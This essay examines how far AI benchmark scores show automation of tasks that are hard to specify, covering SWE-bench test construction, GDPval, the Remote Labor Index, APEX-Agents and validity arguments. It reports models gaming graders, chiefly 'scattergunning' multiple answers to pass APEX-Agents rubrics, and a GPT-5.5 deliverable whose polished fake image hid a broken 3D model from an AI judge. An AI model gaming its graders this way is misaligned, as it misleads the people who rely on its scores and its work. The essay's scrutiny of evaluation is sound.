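# How far benchmark results show automation of tasks that are hard to specify in advance

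## What benchmarks score and what makes a task hard to specify

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that people use to compare AI systems. A grader gives each of a system's attempts a pass, a fail or a number of points, and companies report the total in their announcements. There are benchmarks for mathematics, medicine, law, programming and office work. Top scores on many of them came close to the maximum during 2025 and 2026.

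A task is automated when people accept the AI's output and use it without redoing or repairing it. A high benchmark score doesn't establish this, because a good attempt at a task may still need repair. A lot of paid work also starts without a clear task. A client wants a website to feel more serious, or a manager wants to know why sales fell. Somebody has to decide what the job is, and later somebody has to recognise a good result without a written description of one.

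A specification is a statement of what would count as success, made before the work starts. A task is hard to specify when nobody can state its success conditions fully in advance, even if experts recognise a good result afterwards. Benchmarks need some standard to score against, so they are poorly suited to measuring such tasks. How poorly depends on how people build them, and the best documented case comes from programming.

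### How a finished code change becomes a test item

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from work that programmers had already done on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. Users write issues to report faults or request features. To resolve an issue, someone proposes a set of edits to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Careful contributors also supply tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result.

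OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces an item about Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs for mistakes. One of Pylint's components, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's parts. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints (notes in the code that state what sort of value a variable holds), gave a short example, and asked for "something like" the variable's type in the drawing. A contributor wrote a fix with tests, and the maintainers merged it.

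The benchmark's builders make each task from that history alone. They restore the repository, the project's stored code, to its state just before the merge and give the model the text of the issue as its prompt. The contributor's fix serves as the reference solution and the contributor's tests as the grader, and the model sees neither. When the model has finished, a script applies its edits and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the model has fixed the problem, and tests that passed all along check whether it has broken anything else. The model must pass every test to get any credit.

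Most code changes cannot be turned into benchmark items scored by tests. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests on the old and new code, and discarded every candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

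OpenAI filtered the SWE-bench items further in 2024. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 items and kept 500 that had clear descriptions and apparently fair tests. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in model announcements. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators estimated an engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the fixes, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. It also cites an Amazon count in which 87% of the items were bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% reorganisations of existing code. Brand and Denain attribute the prevalence of small bug fixes largely to how the items were selected. Merged changes that come with new tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, and the human review then removed vaguely scoped issues that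 an engineer with more context might still have solved.

Cleaning vague descriptions and arbitrary tests out of a benchmark is reasonable, because a model's failure on an item with both shows nothing. But each round of cleaning also removes vagueness, which is what makes a task hard to specify.

### What people settled before the model started

The set-up has merits. Brand and Denain point out that the model receives what a maintainer would see, the code and the complaint, and that it has a lot to search, since the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The model can also solve the problem in a way that the original contributor never thought of. But people have already made several decisions for the model before it starts.

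Every item in SWE-bench comes from a complaint that maintainers thought worth acting on. They could have answered instead that the behaviour was intended, that the feature was not worth its upkeep, or that the real fault lay in another program. A model that gave one of these answers, or asked the user a question, would score zero.

The benchmark's tests define what counts as a solution, and they sometimes include requirements that the model was not given. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a contributor fixed three separate faults in one function with a single pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of the faults, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed on the other two.

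In some early experiments, Jimenez and colleagues also told the model where to look. One version gave it the files that the human author had edited, which they noted was less realistic because an engineer may not know those files beforehand. Claude 2, the best model they tested, went from resolving 1.96% of issues to 4.8%. When they also cut the files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%, three times its original score. Current systems find the files themselves, but the comparison remains a rare measurement of how much a model gains when someone else has already decided where to look.

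The tests also define what counts as done. The pylint contributor's solution happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name from a particular file. The issue doesn't mention this function. A model that corrects the diagrams using a function with a different name fails with an import error before any diagram test runs.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-bench Pro, traces such mismatches to the source material. People wrote these issues and pull requests to work together, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, merged code and tests do not always form a clearly specified task. The prompt contains the opening complaint and the grader runs the final tests, but the task omits the discussion in between, where people worked out what they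 wanted.

### What a grader can detect

A grader is whatever turns an output into a score. Benchmarks use three kinds: automatic tests, rubrics, and experts who compare the output with human work.

Automatic tests are cheap, fast and consistent. The same program gets the same verdict every time, and a laboratory can run it thousands of times in training as well as in testing. But a test only examines behaviour at the points its author thought to check. Jimenez and colleagues warned in the original paper that tests alone were not enough, since code from language models was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code. In the cases they read closely, the human solutions frequently improved the structure of the program and headed off future problems as well as the one in the issue. The tests gave no credit for that. (Maintainers who review AI code by hand do look at such things.)

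Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 items of SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that the description did not give, as in the pylint case, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned, as in the SymPy case. Including a few other defects, 59.4% of the items were faulty. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, because the sample left out the items that o3 solved consistently, but the 82 faulty items are already 16% of the full 500. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because the tests are so loose that an incomplete fix passes. It explains that contributors write tests to validate one specific change, not as a neutral standard for every possible solution.

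A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an output. Rubrics can cover qualities that a program cannot test. For a briefing note on a planned merger, the criteria might be whether the note names the main legal risk, gives the right deadline, and recommends a course of action. But a rubric provides no way to deduct points for a mistake its author did not foresee, or to reward an idea better than anything on the list. Vaguer criteria, such as "explains the risk clearly", leave the grader to decide what counts as clear, so the rubric does not specify that part of the standard.

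Expert comparison doesn't require a list of criteria. Someone who does the job for a living reads the AI's output next to a human's and says which is better, or whether the AI's is acceptable, taking into account anything they notice. OpenAI says that for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. It calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Experts cost money, get tired and disagree with one another, and in half an hour with a document they will miss faults that emerge only after people have relied on it for a year.

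### Tacit knowledge and ill-structured problems

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. His account helps explain why an expert can recognise quality without being able to list what produces it. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the example of a person who knows how to ride a bicycle but may be unable to say how they keep their balance. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small sensations of tilt and pressure. Polanyi argues that people can describe what they attend to, but can describe the details they rely on in doing so only uncertainly or not at all. He adds that if they turn their whole attention to one of these details, it loses the meaning it had as part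 of the whole.

*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) used Polanyi's remark to explain which work computers had taken over. Conventional programs consist of explicit rules, so a programmer cannot write one for work in which people follow rules that nobody can state. Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox and argued that much of the history of computerisation could have been predicted from it. The paper also identified a way round it, which is to build machines that learn from human examples and so infer the rules that people apply without understanding them. Language models learn in this way, and a model that writes good code has learned a great deal that no programmer wrote down as a rule.

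Polanyi's cyclist might be unable to say how to ride or what counts as riding well. For staying upright, only the procedure is tacit, since even a child can see whether the bicycle has fallen over. For an editor or a wine taster, the standard is tacit too. (*Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi's book on the subject, covers connoisseurship and "unspecifiability" in the same chapter as physical skills.) Learning from examples, or from trial and error, works very well for a tacit procedure as long as the machine can get feedback on whether an attempt succeeded. Calling a task hard to specify is a claim about the standard, and for such tasks Autor's way round Polanyi's paradox works only if someone can judge the attempts.

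In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, listed what a problem needs to be well structured. His main requirements included a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. An architect designing a house has neither. The client states a few wishes, and the architect finds most of the constraints while working, from memory and from the half-finished design. Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. People work on an ill-structured problem by separating out well-structured parts, and much of the effort goes into defining those parts.

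Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were less hopeful. Their paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* described "wicked" problems, such as urban poverty or the route of a motorway. These problems have no definitive formulation, because how people describe them depends on the kind of solution they have in mind. They also have no natural stopping point. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests will rank them differently. Planners also can't practise, because building a motorway changes the city.

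Polanyi, Simon, and Rittel and Webber disagree about where the difficulty lies, and each view implies a different test. If Polanyi is right that experts know more than they can say, evaluators should show them the finished work and ask them to judge it. If Simon is right that structure emerges during the work, a fair test would let the AI ask questions, try things and revise, and would score it partly on the constraints it uncovers. In Simon's terms, a SWE-bench item is an ill-structured problem that somebody has already structured. If Rittel and Webber are right about their motorway, a panel of experts does not help much, because lack of expertise is not what makes the problem hard. The definition of "hard to specify" relies on experts to recognise a good result afterwards, which suits Polanyi's cases and most of Simon's. It suits wicked problems poorly, so there is reason to doubt any claim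 that a benchmark score covers them.

### Hard, long, hard to verify, hard to specify

Arguments about AI and work tend to run four properties together. People call a task "hard" or "fuzzy" and leave open whether it demands rare ability, takes a long time, yields a result that is slow, costly or disputed to check, or lacks a standard that anyone could state beforehand. The properties often occur together, but they come apart:

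| Task | Hard to do | Long | Hard to verify | Hard to specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the Navier–Stokes problem | Extremely | Yes | Not with a proof checker | No |
| Copy 40,000 legible catalogue cards into a database | No | Yes | No, a sample will do | No |
| Predict which of two drugs will lead to fewer deaths over ten years | Yes | No | Yes, it takes ten years | No |
| Plan a weekend in Boston for a friend | No | No | No, ask on Monday | Yes |

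The Navier–Stokes problem is the instructive case, because it shows how far difficulty and specification can diverge. The equations describe how a fluid moves. With *u* for velocity, *p* for pressure, *ν* for viscosity and *f* for any outside force, they read

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  div *u* = 0.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must go on doing so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official problem description, sets out exactly what counts as an answer, which is a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, no outside force acts and a smooth solution always exists, in unbounded space for A and in a periodic setting for B. In C and D, a smooth solution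 sometimes does not exist. To prove C, for instance, a mathematician must show that there are a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force, both fading quickly with distance, for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved statements C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17 hours. The staff had given statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so no agent had to work out what the problem was or what an answer would look like.

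C and D allow an outside force, though one might have preferred a proof in which the fluid breaks down without it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge produced such a proof in November, with heavy use of AI. That preference did not affect whether the September proof counted, because Fefferman's text permits the force. When a specification is complete, arguments about which result is more interesting cannot change whether a result meets it.

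Even here, some judgement is still needed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that people must still check that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. Fefferman's text has an erratum giving a condition on the pressure that the periodic version should have made explicit. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules require at least two years after publication and general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute decides whether a solution has answered the questions in the official description. People verified proofs this way before software could do it, and the process can be slow even when the task is perfectly specified.

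A proof can also meet the specification without giving mathematicians what they wanted from it. Buckmaster, whose collaboration had a Lean-checked proof for the closely related Euler equations in August, called the first AI-generated proof to arrive from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean accepts a valid proof however badly it is written. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tao (2026) argued that the problem matters little for direct physical applications and worried that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil it as a source of further advances. The four statements do not include that purpose. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) later ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. He put Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis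 last. It is an enormous text that exists only in Lean, and mathematicians are still trying to extract its strategy.

That proof gives an odd afterlife to a joke. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from early 2025, opens with a remark by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. The first half has come true. The essay is too old to tell us how well AI now plans weekends, but its examples show where specification gives out. Planning a child's summer involves hundreds of constraints: camp locations, start and end times, age limits, other families' holidays. Anyone with enough patience could write those down. It also involves knowing what to ask the grandparents, when to assume and when to check, and which of two disappointments the child would mind less. That second group is what makes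 the task hard to specify, and making the summer longer or adding more camps would not change it. (Time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measure along the other axis.)

A mathematician who commented on the essay objected to the contrast, arguing that a person who proved a great conjecture would have shown judgement, creativity and the ability to manage complexity, so the achievement should not be treated as narrow. This objection has considerable merit. Fefferman's text specifies what must be proved but not how, and agents that choose which approach to pursue are making choices that no one specified for them. This is the best reason to think that results on hard, checkable problems provide some evidence of judgement. Two features of the OpenAI project weaken that inference. First, a proof checker can test the result, so bad choices are eventually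 exposed, which often doesn't happen when someone plans a family's summer. Second, people made some of the largest choices. After the agents had solved an unforced Euler problem, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful insights between groups.

### How to test what nobody can specify

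The idea of a benchmark for hard-to-specify work seems contradictory. Builders need a written standard to grade answers, but if they can write one, the work was not hard to specify. Every score would then measure performance only on specifiable work, and even a high score would be no evidence about the rest.

Plato's *Meno* contains a similar, older puzzle: how can anyone search for something without knowing what it is, and how would they know they had found it? In Polanyi's reading of the dialogue, which Simpson (2026) describes in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*, scientific discovery presupposes an ability to recognise a problem before its solution is clear. Scientists plainly do this, so they must have some grasp of what they are looking for that they cannot yet put into words.

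Grading a benchmark task requires a standard, but nobody has to state it in advance. Only the assignment has to be specified. For example, an editor who could never define a good opening paragraph can still read two and pick the better one. If the editor does this for a hundred pairs, each with one paragraph written by an AI, the share of pairs in which the editor picks the AI's paragraph is the AI's score.

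Setting the criteria after the work is done is not enough to test work that was not specified in advance. SWE-bench's tests were also written afterward, in a sense, since the pylint contributor submitted them together with a finished solution. But the tests then stayed fixed, and the benchmark applies them to solutions the contributor never imagined. They require every solution to include `get_annotation`, which was just a feature of the contributor's own. An engineer who read a different fix could have seen that the diagrams came out right. Testing unspecified work requires a competent judge who looks at the new answer.

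Using experts as judges has several drawbacks. A test suite can be rerun at almost no cost, but experts must spend hours judging each new model. Their standards drift as they see more examples, and they may vote for polished work whose content doesn't deserve it. The score also reflects the preferences of a particular panel, which raises the question of construct validity, or how far the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. Autor's observation suggests that the cost, at least, may fall. If machines can infer the rules people tacitly apply in doing a job, they may also be able to infer the rules people apply in judging it, given enough recorded verdicts. Someone would then have to keep comparing the machine's verdicts with the experts', especially on work unlike anything in the record.

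Better judging of reports does not test whether an AI can choose the right assignment. Reviewers can say whether a report answers its brief well, but someone else wrote the brief, picked the background documents and decided that the situation called for a report. A test that left those decisions to the AI would have to count "no report is needed" as a possible right answer.

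## From a score to a claim about work

Companies often move from scores to claims about work in a sentence or two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, lists near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics, puzzles and software exploits, and a record on computer use. It also describes the model as handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". That may be true, but a bank would need further premises to infer from those scores whether Astra can do its analysts' work.

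In educational testing, Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. Michael Kane later described the reasoning from test performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to AI. On this view, SWE-bench results can be good evidence that one model fixes small bugs more reliably than another, but poor evidence that AI can automate programming.

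Take the inference "this model scored 80%, so it can automate about 80% of this work". It needs four premises:

1. The score reflects the quality of what the grader examined.
2. The grader examined the part of the output that matters to the people who will use it.
3. The benchmark's items represent the work.
4. The test conditions match the workplace.

Each premise requires different evidence. Evaluators can check whether scores track quality by giving the grader deliberately bad outputs or having experts regrade a sample. To learn whether the graded part matters, they have to ask the people who receive the work what they need from it. To show that the items represent the work, they need records of what workers do all week. To show that the test conditions match the workplace, they need a trial in a workplace, or at least a test that changes one condition at a time.

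Some notation makes the inference exact. Sort the work into types, numbered *i*. Let *b*ᵢ be the fraction of benchmark items of type *i* and *s*ᵢ the model's pass rate on them. Let *w*ᵢ be the fraction of the real work that is of type *i*, and *a*ᵢ the rate at which people at work would use the model's output without redoing or repairing it. Then

score = Σ *b*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,  automated share = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ.

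The premise about representative items concerns the weights, *b* and *w*, and the other three concern whether *s* is close to *a*. Suppose a job is half drafting, where people would use 90% of a model's output, and half design, where they would use 10%. A benchmark that contained only drafting tasks and measured them perfectly would give a score of 90%, but the true figure for the whole job is 50%.

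Even if a score of 80% is accurate, somebody has to check every output when nobody can tell which fifth is bad.

### What the grader leaves unchecked

Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark builders publish a one-page record with four fields. The *represented activity* is the kind of work a task stands for, such as analysis, record-keeping or advising. Builders choose it from 18 kinds that the researchers derived from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The *tested setting* covers the materials, tools and role that the model receives, and the point in the workflow where it starts. The *required work product* is what the next person or system needs to receive. The *evaluated result* is the part of that product that the grader checks.

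Most of the record's value comes from comparing the last two fields. Sometimes the grader doesn't check something that the task or the benchmark's own description requires. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, and the builders should either add the check or claim less. Other times, a real workplace would require something that neither the task nor the benchmark's description mentions. This is a scope boundary, which leaves the score valid for what the builders claimed but limits what others can conclude from it.

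Hua and colleagues take their main example from APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark by Mercor, a company that also sells training and evaluation data. In one task, the model gets a file, `users.csv`, and must write a script that uploads it to a dated location in a simulated cloud storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. No test compares the uploaded rows with the original. The researchers wrote three bad scripts: one uploaded five dummy users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When the researchers added a single line comparing the rows with `users.csv`, all three failed and the reference solution still passed.

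They then read the test code of all 25 public tasks in the benchmark's Integration category. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the deliverable that the source data determined. In 10 they checked some of it, and in 3 they checked none, so a script could deliver altered data and still pass in 13 tasks. They confirmed this by running faulty scripts on two of them. One task was to archive records from a customer-support system. A script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the system, uploaded a table with headings but no rows, and reported zero archived tickets. The gaps were mostly in tasks whose output was a collection of records, where checking a single value is least useful.

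The audit shows that wrong outputs can pass, but not how often models produce them, and a model that uploads the right file earns its point fairly. So nobody can use "13 of 25" to correct the APEX-SWE leaderboard. The missed requirements also weren't hard to specify. The task said to upload `users.csv`, and one line of code could check that. If graders miss requirements this plain, there is less reason to trust them with requirements that are hard to write down.

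Expert graders leave different things out. Hua and colleagues looked at a task from OpenAI's GDPval in which the model plays a federal grant manager and designs a tool for assessing the risk posed by applicants. Experts compare the whole document with one written by a human. A real agency would also need someone to sign off on the tool and file it, but the task doesn't mention these steps, so they fall outside its scope. The public rubric for the same task, however, doesn't check two parts of the prompt itself: the requirement that the tool work for every type of applicant and the exception for conflicts of interest.

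### Three benchmarks of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., OpenAI, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. The model gets a prompt, sometimes with reference files, and returns a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Experts then compare its work with a human professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. The headline figure usually counts both the model's wins and its ties.

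The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The researchers bought old work samples from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633). Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that for work with hard-to-specify aspects, such as design, a deliverable could "technically satisfy rubric elements yet fail professional standards".

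Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The evaluators may well be reliable, but this figure can't show it, because random grading could produce similar agreement. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time.

APEX-Agents, another Mercor benchmark, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals from those fields built 33 simulated projects full of files, many of them irrelevant, and wrote 480 tasks that take an expert about two hours each. An AI grades the results against rubrics. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score at launch of 24.0% for satisfying every item on a task's rubric at the first attempt.

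Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. All the scores have risen since:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts devised them | Past freelance projects | Experts devised them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
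| Grader | Experts compare with human work | Evaluators compare with human work | AI applies a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Later top score | 84.9% (April) | 15.8% (July) | 82.4% (October, revised tasks) |

The April GDPval figure is for GPT-5.5 and comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called odd. Fable 5 holds the Remote Labor Index record. Clark (2026) gave its score as 16.1% in July in *Import AI 464*, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists it as 15.8%. Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4% on APEX-Agents comes from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

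### Why the scores disagree

In February, AI scored 74% on one careful benchmark of professional work, GDPval, and 4% on another, made up of freelance projects. Later results count against task length as an explanation for this gap. Brand and Burnham had given it as one of their reasons, since the freelance projects take people four times as long as the GDPval tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, models' success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

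The kind of work explains more of the gap between the scores. Brand and Burnham point out that models are weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia projects, because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, while GDPval is mostly research and writing. In the notation above, the two benchmarks weight types of work differently, so 74% and 4% could both be accurate.

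GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different standards of success. In GDPval, a model wins by producing something an expert prefers to one human attempt, which is easier when that attempt is weak. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and says that none would pass as finished work. One is a ring design that looks good at first, but its prongs are crudely modelled. It is less clear what GDPval's graders respond to. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on slide decks. It may have been better at the jobs that call for slides, or graders may have rewarded the layout. Brand and Burnham say they don't know what, if anything, the organisers did to make experts judge as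 a paying customer would.

Part of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 4% to 15.8% may come from a better set-up. In early runs, models had one hour and little relevant software. In the July tests, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The change is fair, since a company using the models would want the better set-up too, but it means the trend mixes progress in models with progress in using them. The set-up may also affect scores on APEX-Agents. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation with its own tools, has a top score of 59.1%, from Qwen4 Max.

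The history of APEX-Agents is the most relevant to specification. In July 2026, Mercor's staff noticed that models were raising their scores by giving several answers where the files supported only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The rubrics checked only whether the correct information was present, so a response that included the right figure among wrong ones could pass. A banker who gave a client two valuations and left the client to pick one would not have finished the job. The revised benchmark has a new AI judge that gives no credit for such hedging.

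But some of the hedging had been reasonable, because some tasks had more than one defensible answer. Mercor's experts therefore selected 80 tasks in each field and revised them until each had a single correct answer, often by adding an email or a spreadsheet that stated which convention to use. Bennett and colleagues say that the better specifications raised scores overall. The rise from 30% to 82.4% thus reflects both better models and less ambiguous tasks, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

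The revision did make the tasks more like office work, because the model has to search for the convention. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although the instructions mentioned that messages could hold useful context, and both did much better in the runs where they searched. The models were also inconsistent, and even the steadiest, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts.

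GDPval's scores are high, and its experts judge each output as a whole, so the benchmarks don't consistently show models doing well under a rubric and badly under a human who judges the whole output. Someone would have to grade the same outputs both ways to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the work.

In all three benchmarks, the assignment is settled in advance, and the model receives one prompt, works alone and hands in one result. Mazeika and colleagues went back to freelancers for clarification when a brief was incomplete, and they excluded projects that required talking to a client. Their 15.8% success rate is unusual and valuable because it measures performance against standards of quality that are hard to specify, but it applies only to freelance work after someone else has found out what the client wanted.

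### How much of the economy's work the items cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, checked whether benchmark tasks represent work in general. They used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks to categories in O\*NET, then compared the result with US employment and pay. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model on about nine in ten.

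The benchmark tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work. Very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. No benchmark in the study touches more categories of work than GDPval, whose 220 public tasks touch 47.8% of them, but it has only five public tasks per occupation.

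A count of examples is a crude measure of evidence. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the 19,179 examples, but that is still about 270, and we might learn a lot from 270 good ones. A high count can also overstate the evidence because, as Wang and colleagues warn, a task can belong to a field and still be a simplified fragment of what people in the field do.

They think this pattern arises because benchmark builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. If so, the missing work is missing partly because it is hard to specify or verify, and there is little reason to assume that a pass rate from the covered fields holds in the others.

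### Authority, scattered information and other people

Even a perfect sample of tasks could miss much of what makes a job difficult. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty, which remains when the worker has the goal, the materials and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from having to get them from others. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which would gain from demand for new kinds of benchmark, and the other two are at Copenhagen Business School.

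One example is a human resources employee who must determine the official start date of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant's files, a benefits administrator's records and the memories of former employees. Some of these conflict, some are confidential, and there is a deadline. Lack of authority can also be an obstacle, even when there is nothing to work out. A nurse may know exactly how to give a routine dose of a drug but can't give it until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it.

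Barres and colleagues identify six things that make tasks hard to specify in advance: dependence between tasks, dispersed information, authority, timing, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the work. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and record which of the six each benchmark included, with a supporting quotation for each. Only 118 benchmarks, or 23%, included any, and only four included knowledge held by colleagues. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index included none. The share that included at least one rose from one of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those from 2026, and there are many more that include at least one outside the prominent group.

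This finding is about tests, so a model might handle all six very well without the survey showing it. The survey does cite one direct measurement, from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Barres helped to create. Success dropped substantially when an agent had to guide a user through steps instead of doing everything itself. But the user was simulated, and researchers disagree about how well simulated people stand in for real ones.

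A task can also be organisationally difficult without being hard to specify. Finding the merged employees' correct start dates is hard because of a lack of access, but anyone who gathered the documents could say what a right answer looks like. A request to make the company "feel like one team again" after the merger would be hard to specify even for someone with every document and full authority. Real jobs involve both kinds of difficulty, and a benchmark that added colleagues and approval rules would cover only the organisational kind.

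A firm can respond to the mismatch by reproducing the test conditions in the office. It can put the files in one folder, write a complete brief and name one person to approve the result. Many firms will probably do this, and the benchmark scores will then apply better to their work. But someone still has to write the brief. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these benchmarks to shift professionals' time from carrying out tasks to planning, delegating and checking, as coding agents have done for programmers. This would change professionals' work a lot, but they would still do the part that is hard to specify.

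### Prediction without resemblance

A defender of benchmarks can reject much of this, because a test doesn't have to resemble what it predicts. A blood test, for example, doesn't resemble the disease it detects. If models with higher mathematics scores are reliably more useful in law offices, then a mathematics score is evidence of how useful a model will be there, and it can be used without filling in the four fields. Hua and colleagues accept that a simpler measure can support rankings and forecasts in an area where it has a proven record of prediction.

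The reply is right about what is possible, but whether any particular benchmark has such a record is an empirical matter. Because human evaluation is expensive, researchers at the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, for which it reproduced the human success rate of about 3%. On two newer models, its scores were much higher than those of human evaluators: 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. The judge was still good at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking across all of them. But a claim about automation depends on how much work a model can do, and the judge's estimates of that were two to three times too high for the newer models.

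One of its failures involved an attractive picture of a bathroom that GPT-5.5 had made with an image generator and delivered alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover that the picture is fake, and current AI systems are bad at operating 3D software. As models improve, they can produce convincing work before they can produce correct work, so a proxy calibrated on weaker models may fail. Scattergunning had a similar effect on APEX-Agents, where scores tracked quality less closely once models began answering in a way that the rubrics rewarded.

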